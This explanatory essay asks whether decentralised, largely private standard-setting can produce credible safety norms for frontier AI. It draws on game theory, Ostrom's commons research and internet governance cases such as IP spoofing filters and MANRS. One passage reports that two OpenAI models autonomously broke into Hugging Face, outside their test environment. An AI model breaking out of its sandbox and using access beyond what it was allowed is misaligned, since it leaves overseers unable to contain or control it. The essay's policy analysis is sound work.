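# Can decentralised standard-setting produce credible frontier AI safety norms?

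## What are decentralised safety standards, and when is a norm credible?

In decentralised standard-setting, several bodies make rules and specifications, and none has final authority over the others. In artificial intelligence (AI), those bodies include the companies that build the most capable models, their associations, standards organisations, government testing institutes and legislatures. The main alternative is centralised regulation, where one public authority makes and enforces binding rules for its territory. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about which arrangement keeps advanced AI safer, and in particular about whether anyone can rely on norms set by many bodies, often private ones.

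By 2024 public and private actors had drawn up hundreds of sets of ethical principles for AI, according to *Governing AI With Intelligence* in Issues in Science and Technology, and legislators in the United States and Europe had introduced hundreds of bills. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a draft report that sorts AI policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, with eight distinct layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. The policy specialists who discussed the draft mostly did not see this growth as a problem in itself. But the number of instruments is weak evidence of whether any of them changes what developers do.

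### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Some writers use an absolute threshold instead. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, reserves the term for highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. A relative definition excludes a model once newer ones overtake it, even if it remains dangerous, while a danger threshold keeps it in scope and covers more developers as the technology spreads. The planners of a new industry standards body already face this question. Li (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that they do not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, but that a developer could be included if one of its models reached the threshold.

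The dangers at issue are mostly large. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

A norm is a shared expectation about how developers should behave, whether or not it is written down or binding. For example, the expectation that a company will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it is a norm even if no law requires the test. Most safety norms limit what developers may do. Others, such as a duty to publish test results, narrow the gap between what a company knows about its model and what everyone else knows.

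A standard is narrower. It is a written, agreed specification of a product, a test or a way of working, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Fort sorts standards by purpose into five types: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and the interfaces between systems. A shared definition of "incident" is a terminology standard, a required plan for responding to incidents is a process standard, and a threshold above which a model counts as too dangerous to release is a product testing standard. As of 2024, the formal standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and had only begun work on processes, and most of their work concerned AI in general.

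Many people use the word "standard" more loosely. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses it for any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", whether or not a formal organisation has codified it. This includes company policies and industry best practice. Brundage also points out that many formally codified standards are behind paywalls and have few readers, so formal codification guarantees less than a newcomer might think.

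According to Fort, the two best-established standards bodies in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Both are private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes. Their members decide by consensus, and industry usually leads.

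Regulation consists of binding rules made by a public authority. A voluntary standard can become binding when lawmakers cite it in a law. The European Union (EU) has a decades-old procedure for linking laws and standards, the New Legislative Framework, in which the law states a requirement and standards show how to meet it.

### From a written standard to a penalty

In food safety, an authority sets a standard that limits how much of a contaminant a food may contain. A laboratory then tests samples from a batch against that limit. This is conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. If the batch fails, the consequence is that the seller cannot sell it.

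Brundage describes the same structure for frontier AI, consisting of standards, incentives for developers to follow them and evidence that they do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a version in which the government defines hazard levels, independent examiners work inside the companies, and companies that hide known risks face penalties. It criticises present practice, in which developers choose their own safeguards and police themselves.

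Conformity assessment varies in strength. A developer can check itself and declare the result, hire an outside auditor, or seek a certificate from a body that buyers and regulators recognise. In AI, the depth of access matters about as much as who does the checking. Some outside testers see only the product that any customer can use, while others read training data and internal documents. A tester with only the public product can find out whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, but not how the company decided to release the model or what its staff do with more capable models in-house.

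Whistleblower protection provides a different kind of evidence. Brundage argues that if employees can safely report violations and none do, outsiders have some reason to think that no flagrant violation has occurred. This inference depends on how well employees are protected.

The consequence of breaking a norm need not come from the state. Brundage's list of possible sources includes insurers, investors, corporate and government buyers, and controls on imports of restricted computing hardware. Several of these could act as gatekeepers, actors that control something developers need and can withhold it from those who break a norm.

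In the EU, public bodies now handle every step from making the rules to enforcing them. The AI Act's legal obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) calls this the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

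### One centre or many, public or private

Arguments about decentralisation often conflate the number of bodies that set norms with whether those bodies are public or private. The two vary independently, and AI has a current or planned example of every combination.

| | One centre | Many centres |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch | Frontier safety frameworks, which developers write for themselves |
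| Public | The EU's AI Office, which does for general-purpose models in the EU what a national regulator does for one country | AI safety institutes, the testing bodies of the UK, the US, Japan and other governments |

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The planned authority would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes it as a project without government oversight. AI safety institutes are state bodies whose technical staff evaluate models and contribute to standards, among other work. Each institute answers to its own government.

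Private control and inconsistency between companies need different remedies. Merging all the company frameworks under one industry authority would remove the inconsistency but leave control in private hands. Handing them to twenty national agencies would end private control but might make the inconsistency worse. A critic who says only that "companies write their own rules" could be asking for either change.

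Centralisation is also a matter of degree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) places world trade near the centralised end, because the World Trade Organization covers most of it, and environmental treaties well towards the decentralised end. The degree also depends on the territory considered. The AI Office is the single centre for general-purpose models inside the EU but one of many worldwide. Even within the EU, national authorities handle much of the enforcement against other high-risk AI systems, and Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point.

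These choices raise two persistent concerns, fragmentation and capture. Cihon and colleagues define fragmentation as a patchwork of organisations that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Capture occurs when a rule-maker or checker is steered towards the interests of those it should constrain. Cihon and colleagues find that this can happen whether there is one central body or many. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single body, while having many parallel bodies favours those who can afford to send people to all of them.

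The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom used the term polycentric governance for rule by many overlapping, partly independent decision centres, such as the police forces and water agencies of large American metropolitan areas. The term does not imply disorder, since the centres may compete, cooperate and adjust to one another under some shared rules.

In a multistakeholder process, companies, governments, civil society and technical experts take part together. The best-known example is the management of the internet's domain names. Formal openness does not guarantee that all these groups will be represented. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants found ISO's processes hard for civil society and small organisations to enter.

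A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Scholars apply the term mainly to treaties and international organisations, whereas "polycentric governance" can describe a single city.

### Four tests of a credible norm

A credible norm is one that people outside the company can rely on. It has to pass four tests:

- Content: what the norm requires reduces risk.
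- Compliance: developers follow it when that is costly.
- Visibility: outsiders can tell whether developers follow it.
- Consequences: a breach costs the developer something.

Brundage's triad covers content, visibility and consequences. Compliance needs a separate test because every company can follow a norm simply because it requires only what they would have done anyway. That record doesn't show whether they will still follow it when a rival is about to release a stronger model. Compliance is informative when following the norm meant delay, expense or embarrassment.

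One example is the expectation that developers tell the public about serious safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform outside their test environment where developers share AI models. The norm's content is good, since other companies can repair their defences once they know how such a break-in happened. The evidence of compliance is thin but favourable. OpenAI admitted an embarrassing incident, although a break-in on another company's platform is hard to keep quiet.

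The norm fails on visibility because outsiders see only the incidents that companies report, so they cannot tell a silent developer from a safe one. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the episode from a company blog post. The norm also fails on consequences because it is only a public expectation, and a developer that keeps quiet faces a penalty only if some other rule applies to it. The AI Act may be such a rule, since by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

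A norm can also be verifiable and backed by strong penalties but do little for frontier safety. The AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Anyone with the right detector can look for the marks, and violators face heavy fines. But a watermark does almost nothing to reduce the risks from weapons or loss of control.

The tests also depend on one another. For example, a breach must be detected before anyone can punish it. A norm can also meet the tests to different degrees at different developers. The same norm may hold firmly at a company that could lose large government contracts and hardly at all at one that has none.

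### Why legitimacy is a separate matter

A body has legitimacy when others accept its right to set rules for them, or when its claim to that right is justified. None of the four tests measures this. Suppose three leading developers agreed on demanding safety tests, opened their records to auditors and cut off shared resources to any member that cheated. Their norm could pass all four tests, and a smaller competitor could still question their right to define safety for the whole industry.

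In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the reaction of Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who writes them and whose interests they protect.

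Legitimacy can conflict with good content. Fort rates three groupings of countries for writing international AI standards. A small group, the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, rates high on expertise and speed of response but low on legitimacy. A globally inclusive group, similar to SC 42's membership, rates low on expertise and speed but high on legitimacy. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible because the broad participation that makes rules acceptable also slows the work and dilutes the expertise behind it.

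Legitimacy still affects safety indirectly. A company or government that rejects a rule-maker's authority has a ready reason to ignore its rules or set up a rival body with easier ones. Weak legitimacy at the outset can therefore lead to non-compliance some years later.

### Who sets the norms in December 2026

Few of the bodies now writing norms for frontier AI can make them binding. The United States has kept to what Duball calls a self-regulatory framework (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The safety pledges that six companies made to the White House in September remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The planned industry authority would write standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined when Stan (2026)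 reported on the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

| Body | Main output | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual developers | Frontier safety frameworks | Only the developer, by its own promise, unless a law or contract adds force |
| Frontier Model Forum (an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded) | Best practices | No |
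| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not yet operating |
| ISO and IEC, through SC 42 | International AI standards | No, unless a law or contract cites them |
| CEN-CENELEC (European standards bodies) | Standards that support the AI Act | Not by themselves; their force comes through the Act |
| IEEE (a professional association of engineers) | Technical standards and best practices | No, unless a law or contract cites them |
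| International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) | Preparatory work on AI standards | No |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | AI Risk Management Framework | No |
| AI safety institutes | Model evaluations and guidance | Generally no |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | AI Principles | No |
| G7 (a group of large advanced economies) | Code of conduct for AI developers | No |
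| White House AI task force | Pledges by six companies | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Information requests, corrective orders and fines under the AI Act | Yes, providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| Legislatures and governments with AI laws, including the EU and China | Statutes and regulations | Yes, within their territory |

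## When do voluntary standards hold without a regulator?

Many voluntary standards hold without enforcement because companies that break them lose money immediately. For example, a firm whose plugs don't fit standard sockets loses sales even if no inspector checks them. But a firm that skips an expensive safety test usually saves money, and outsiders may never find out. Two simple games model this difference.

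### Plugs and precautions

In a coordination game, each player's best choice is to match the others. Suppose two manufacturers each pick a plug shape. The first number in each cell is Firm 1's payoff and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 makes shape X | Firm 2 makes shape Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes shape X** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 makes shape Y** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If both firms make X, either firm's payoff falls from 10 to 0 if it switches alone, so both stay. Network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, work the same way. The firms may still disagree about which shape to adopt. If Firm 1 already has a factory for X and Firm 2 has one for Y, Firm 1 might get 10 and Firm 2 might get 7 when both make X, and the reverse when both make Y. Each firm would lobby for its own shape, but once they agree on one, neither gains by switching alone.

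In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose there are two developers, and a safety precaution costs the one who takes it 6 and reduces the danger to each by an amount worth 4.

| | Developer 2 takes the precaution | Developer 2 skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 takes the precaution** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Developer 1 skips it** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

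Each developer gains 2 by skipping the precaution, so both skip and end up with 0, although each would get 2 if both took it. With more developers, the benefit of everyone taking the precaution grows, but each developer still gains by skipping. If six developers all take it, each gets 18 (six benefits of 4, minus the cost of 6), but any one of them could get 20 by skipping.

In *Coordination and collaboration*, Arthur Stein (1982) used this distinction to explain why some international agreements need policing and others don't. He called an agreement "self-enforcing" if a party that departs from it is hurt immediately by its own departure, rather than by later punishment from others. In the book version, which opens with the chapter *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, his examples include air traffic control, where English is the fallback language and a convention is enough. Arms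 control is a prisoner's dilemma, so the treaties have to define cheating, make it observable and set up monitoring. Stein also noticed that a party abandoning a coordination standard does so openly, to pull the others to its preferred version, whereas a party cheating in a prisoner's dilemma hides it.

Abbott and Snidal (2000) applied the same split to standards in *International "Standards" and International Governance* and argued that the two kinds typically call for different mixes of private and public governance.

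Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a developer that cooperates gets 2 in every round, while one that cheats gets 4 once and then 0 in every later round if its rival never cooperates again. If δ is the weight a developer puts on the next round, including the chance that there will be one, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ must be at least 0.5. Stein doubted that repetition helps states much, because states can disappear and a single round can matter enormously. The same doubt applies to developers who think that whoever first builds a much stronger system will win permanently, because their δ is low.

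### The compliance condition

Both games reduce to one comparison. A developer that cares only about its expected gains complies with a norm when

c ≤ pL + R

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that a breach is detected, L is the loss that follows detection and R is the private benefit of complying. For plugs, R is larger than c, so firms comply even when p is zero. In the precaution game c is 6 and R is 4, so an expected penalty of 2 would be enough to make complying as attractive as skipping.

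For a costlier norm with c = 100, R = 20 and L = 400, the condition becomes 100 ≤ 400p + 20, so outsiders have to catch at least one breach in five (p ≥ 0.2). If they catch only one in ten, L has to be at least 800.

In practice, p has to account for every step between a breach and its consequence. If testers notice half of all breaches and customers react to 30% of those, the effective p is 0.15, which is too low here. L cannot exceed the company's value, however much damage its breach does to others. The developer also acts on its own estimates of p and L, which may be underestimates.

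None of this strictly requires a state. American nuclear operators fund an institute that inspects their plants, which raises p. Web browser makers can shut out the firms that vouch for websites if those firms break the rules, which raises L.

Standards can also lower c. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in a post on AI standard-setting, argue that a precise written standard saves a company the work of developing the practice itself, and that the antitrust protection US law gives to genuine standard-setting makes it less risky for laboratories to work together on safety. A researcher who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied that standards have trouble influencing the leading companies, because they mostly spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else. This seems right, and it is a problem for frontier safety, because the companies that matter most developed the practices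 themselves and so save the least work.

### Which game do developers face?

Agreeing on a shared test format is much like agreeing on a plug standard. If developers describe their tests for dangerous abilities in the same way, outside evaluators can compare models and reuse their tools. Each developer will prefer the format that suits its own models, but once buyers and testers settle on one, a developer that leaves makes its own results harder to use. However, an agreement on an undemanding test can be as stable as one on a demanding test, and it covers only how to report a result, not whether to act on it.

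Agreeing on what counts as an incident is a coordination problem, but reporting incidents is a prisoner's dilemma, because the company that reports bears the embarrassment and legal exposure while its rivals learn from the report without bearing either. One remedy is to share reports only among companies that file their own. This raises R, since a company that files nothing loses access to everyone else's reports. But it also keeps the reports from the public, and a company could still file minor incidents and hide serious ones.

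Voluntary standards are hardest to maintain when they require developers to delay a release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower capability development so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, the heads of rival developers, soon voiced support. Their support is weaker evidence that they would slow down than it looks, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants everyone else to slow down. The same paper models two firms that can pause or advance. Once capabilities pass a safety threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms that are level with each other pause while they are not too far above the threshold, but race once they are well beyond it. A likely reason is that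 the model's risk rises more and more slowly with distance from the threshold, so one further step adds little danger for a firm already far above it. If real developers behave like this, a voluntary pause becomes harder to get as the danger grows.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, according to a finding by Fudenberg and Koh summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Uncertainty about the danger itself may also make it harder. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to climate experiments in which players had to contribute enough jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among those who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Nobody knows where the equivalent threshold is for AI.

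### How a race raises the cost of complying

A safety test takes staff time and computing power, and in a race the developer may also fall behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game, first designed by Domingos and Han, that shows how much falling behind can add to the cost of safety. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe costs money and moves a company forward by 1, while Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 but adds to its private risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize, which tied leaders split.

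If both companies choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie at 9 and share the prize. If one chooses Unsafe just once, it finishes on 9.5 and wins the whole prize. Staying safe throughout therefore means paying for the precautions and giving up half the prize in exchange for a somewhat lower risk of a setback.

The same effect appears in the compliance condition. Suppose the precaution still costs 100 directly, but the delay raises by ten percentage points the chance of losing a market position worth 2,000. That adds 200, so c is now 300 and p has to be at least 0.7. If the delay raises the chance by twenty points, c is 500 and the required p is 1.2, so even perfect monitoring would fail. Only a larger penalty would work, and with p at 0.5, L would have to reach 960.

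Some experimental evidence suggests that competitive position drives behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. People playing a stylised game are only a rough guide to company boards, but the pattern suggests that the first breach is more likely to come from a developer that is losing than from the leader, and that others will follow. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that distrust and a large gap between the value of winning and the value of losing make the problem worse, and that close rivalry at the front may do so too. Frontier AI in 2026 probably has all three features.

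### When one breach is enough

For some dangers, safety depends on the least careful developer. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called a shared good "weakest-link" when the amount everyone enjoys equals the smallest individual contribution, as with a sea wall that many landowners maintain. Preventing the release of a model that can help build a biological weapon is roughly like this, since one release may be enough to enable an attack. Safety research is closer to what he called "best-shot", where the largest contribution counts, because one good method can serve everyone if its inventor publishes it.

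If each of six developers independently complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. With ten developers it is about 0.60. For all six to comply with probability 0.95, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.991. If the 0.95 is a yearly figure, the chance that all six comply for three years running is about 0.40.

Treating the developers' decisions as independent is a simplification, since they share investors, customers and competitive pressures and watch one another. The chance that all six comply would be 0.95 if they always complied or breached together, and 0.70 if their breaches never coincided. The independent figure of 0.74 is near the bottom of that range. Some positive correlation is likely, which would make full compliance more likely than 0.74, but would also mean that when one developer breaches, several probably do. Some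 developers have written this link into policy. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's rules allow it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

The calculation also leaves out incentives, which can have the opposite effect. In a weakest-link situation, a developer that slacks reduces its own protection, so it has less reason to free-ride on others' efforts. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is considerably milder here than in the ordinary case, where contributions add up. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that free-riding is lowest in the weakest-link case.

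Suppose the precaution in the precaution game still costs 6 but gives each developer a benefit of 8 only if everyone takes it. A developer then does better by complying when the others comply, with a net gain of 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. Complying is worthwhile only if the developer is at least 75% confident that all the others will comply. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of complying, that confidence is about 77% in a group of six, so complying is just worthwhile. In a group of ten it is about 63%, and a careful developer would skip the precaution. Private information makes cooperation harder still. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that when participants know only their own costs, a weakest-link game has several stable outcomes and even the best of them is inefficient.

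### Do Ostrom's principles fit frontier developers?

Elinor Ostrom's fieldwork is the strongest evidence that people can escape such traps without a regulator. She studied shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and looked for what the long-lived arrangements had in common. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), updates her list of design principles and reports a review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás of more than 100 studies. Two-thirds of the studies found that robust systems met most of the principles and failed ones did not.

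| Principle | Does it hold among frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Partly. Few companies build frontier models, but newcomers blur the edge, and the "resource" is a shared margin of safety that nobody can mark off |
| Rules fit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Partly. Companies tailor their frameworks to their own models, but a developer that delays pays for a benefit everyone shares |
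| Most people affected can help change the rules | No. The public bears much of the risk and has little say in company rules |
| Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both conduct and the resource | Weakly. Rivals see little of each other's unreleased models, and no agreed measure shows how much danger there is |
| Penalties start low and rise with repeated breaches | Not among developers themselves, though the EU's AI Office has a range of powers |
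| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not yet. The planned industry authority might provide one |
| The government recognises the users' right to make rules | Largely, in the United States |
| Layers of governance that nest inside one another | Partly. Company, industry and government layers exist, but few formal links join them |

The weak monitoring matters most. Ostrom cites a study of 178 groups of forest users in which more monitoring went with denser forest, even after allowing for how dependent the users were on the forest and how well they knew and trusted each other. Penalties in her cases were also milder than theory suggests. She found no case where users relied on the threat never to cooperate again, as the repeated game above requires.

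In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight people privately decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The best total for the group was 36, and standard theory predicted 64. Groups that could not communicate overused the resource even more than predicted. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum, after subtracting the fines. In a related experiment in Colombian villages, an outside rule with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection worked less well than letting people talk face to face. So rules that developers design themselves might outperform a weakly enforced official rule. But Ostrom's subjects saw the group's total after every round and could tell when someone had cheated, whereas frontier developers have no comparable figure.

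Ostrom's successes were small, local and observable, as when a fisher can see a neighbour's boat. The obvious objection is that global problems are different. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, answered a version of this objection for climate change. She argued that cutting emissions also brings local benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner city air, so households and cities have reasons to act before any treaty exists. She also argued that small efforts add up, that places learn from each other's experiments, and that waiting for a global agreement maximises everyone's risk. But she listed free-riding and leakage, where polluting activity moves to places with laxer rules, among the problems, and described an international treaty as a necessary part of the long-term solution.

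The reply applies only partly to frontier AI. Unlike the world's emitters, frontier developers are few enough to negotiate directly. Some precautions also benefit the company that takes them. Good security protects its trade secrets, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. For norms like these, R is substantial and Ostrom's optimism seems reasonable. Delaying a release has much smaller private benefits, and customers and investors can move to a faster rival, which is a form of leakage. Emissions cuts also add up, so cuts by five countries do some good even if a sixth makes none. With a weakest-link danger, where one careless developer is enough to cause the harm, precautions by five others may do little more than delay it.

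## What does internet governance show?

The internet's core protocols come from a body that cannot compel anyone to use them, yet almost every connected device follows them. People who think decentralised standard-setting can work for frontier AI often cite this success. However, most of those protocols solve coordination problems, like the choice of plug shape, so their success is weak evidence about precautions that burden one party and protect others. The internet also needs some precautions of that sort, and they have mostly failed to spread unless somebody powerful could punish the companies that skipped them.

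### How the IETF works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. Anyone can join an IETF working group by subscribing to its mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, not their employers. A participant posts a draft, the group debates and revises it, and a steering group of senior engineers decides whether to approve it as a standard.

IETF groups decide by "rough consensus", a phrase from a 1992 talk by the engineer David Clark, who paired it with "running code". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that groups do not vote, partly because the IETF has no members and so nobody could say who had a vote. The chair looks for technical objections that the group has not answered. If 100 people support a protocol but nobody answers a few people's warning that it will congest the network, there is no consensus.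 If a company loses an argument and then gets 100 of its employees to post messages supporting its design, the chair can disregard them unless they bring a new argument. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against an idea, because humming looks less like voting than a show of hands does.

This makes it harder to win by packing the meeting, but it depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick wrote the document partly because many groups had started treating a majority as a consensus. It also suits questions that engineers can settle by analysis or experiment, such as whether a protocol will congest a network. Engineers can't settle how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable in this way, and a chair who ruled that the group had "answered" an objection about it would be making a political choice.

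"Running code" is a check on the content of a standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) requires several independent parties to implement a specification and test that their versions work together before it can become a full Internet Standard. The equivalent for frontier AI would be for several laboratories to run a test for dangerous abilities and get consistent results before anyone adopts it as a standard. In practice the IETF is looser, since a specification can usually enter the standards track without any implementation, and some very widely used protocols never advance beyond that first level.

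The IETF cannot make anyone use its standards. Bradner's 1996 document describes the internet as running on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols, and its draft replacement, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), keeps the phrase. Nottingham, who works on web standards, reports that newcomers who expect the IETF to punish violations are usually told, "There are no standards police." *Establishing the Protocol Police* (Grover et al., 2021) is an April Fools' specification for such a force.

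The IETF rarely needs an enforcer, because a computer that doesn't follow the basic protocols can't load a web page or send an email. The private benefit of complying, R, is therefore very large, but it is smaller when the old standard still works. In the 1990s the IETF published IPv6, a new addressing scheme, because the old one would run out of addresses. Operators who stayed on the old scheme could still reach nearly everything, and by the mid-2020s only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6.

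### Filtering forged addresses

Every packet of data carries its sender's address, which the sender can falsify. An attacker can therefore send thousands of small requests in a victim's name, and the servers that receive them will send their much larger replies to the victim. The operator of the attacker's own network is well placed to prevent this, because it knows which addresses its customers use and can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different one. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), which the IETF published as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38), described this method and urged all internet providers to adopt it.

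The filter blocks attacks that start inside the operator's network but doesn't protect the operator from attacks that start elsewhere. The operator therefore bears the cost while the rest of the internet gets the benefits (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020, *SAVing the Internet*). The cost is modest, mostly staff time and some risk of blocking a customer's legitimate traffic. But R is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, because a victim usually can't tell which network the forged packets came from.

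Outsiders can't check whether a network filters out forged packets, because someone has to run the test from inside it. The Spoofer project, now run by the research group CAIDA, recruits volunteers to install a program that sends forged packets to the project's servers, which record whether the packets arrive. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, by Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, found that 25.2% of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let out at least some forged packets. It also found no measurable increase in filtering over the previous decade.

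The figure has barely moved since. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which covers a rolling twelve months, showed 202 of 777 networks (26%) failing at least partly in late 2026. Both figures exclude tests from behind the address-sharing routers that most homes use. With those tests included, the share was 22.0% in 2019 and is now 21.6%.

These numbers come from volunteers, who aren't a random sample of the internet, and the tests probably miss some failures. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified networks that forwarded packets with plainly invalid source addresses. Of those that Spoofer's volunteers had recently tested, 63% had passed the test. Some of these networks may have filters with gaps. 26 years after BCP 38, a cheap and well-understood precaution is still missing from about a quarter of tested networks.

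Telling operators about the problem has not helped much. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test, and saw no drop in the rate of repairs when they stopped. They were more hopeful about public lists of failing networks, which they began posting to operators' mailing lists in 2018. In the year after the lists began, the share of failing networks that made repairs rose from 21% to 31% in Brazil and from 16% to 24% in the United States. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and Brazil also had a training programme for operators. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of such notifications, in which no method did significantly better than sending nothing.

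The lists can matter little to an individual operator. ACS-INTERNET, a network listed in CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), first failed in September 2016 and was still failing nine years later. It apparently fixed the problem in March 2026, according to CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026).

### What did MANRS change?

In 2014 a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), whose members publicly commit to a list of good practices. As with the pledges AI developers have made to the White House, companies sign up voluntarily and gain some reputation from doing so.

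Filtering forged addresses is one of the practices, although it is optional for ordinary internet providers. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 member organisations had committed to it. Luckie and colleagues compared two sets of tests on members' networks. In the tests that members had probably run themselves, often as part of joining, 11% of the networks let forged packets out. In the tests that more likely came from visitors, 25% did, close to the 22% among networks in general. Each sample has only about 100 networks, and they inferred who ran each test from the type of connection. Still, one would expect this pattern if members checked only the part of the network they were going to show. Company-run safety tests of AI models are open to the same problem.

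MANRS looks better on its other practices, which concern routing, in which networks announce to each other the addresses they can reach. A network can hijack traffic by announcing addresses that belong to someone else. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart et al., 2022) found that over 95% of member networks met the requirement to register their own addresses in a trusted database, and over 83% met the requirement to filter out false announcements. Members were also more likely than non-members to follow these practices.

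The gap between the practices is roughly what the compliance condition predicts. Registering addresses protects the network that does it, filtering false routes protects its customers and others, and filtering forged source addresses protects almost only strangers. It is less clear how much of the good behaviour MANRS caused, because careful operators are more likely to join. When more than half of the newer IPv6 address space gained this kind of protection in 2022, MANRS (2023) said it could not claim the milestone as a direct result of its work. Enforcement is also light. The Internet Society, the non-profit that hosted the scheme, sent members private monthly reports on their conformance and declined to publicly name those that fell short.

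### Web certificates and the power of browsers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to verify that the server belongs to the bank. The site proves this with a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to an encryption key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the authorities they trust, and a browser shows a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

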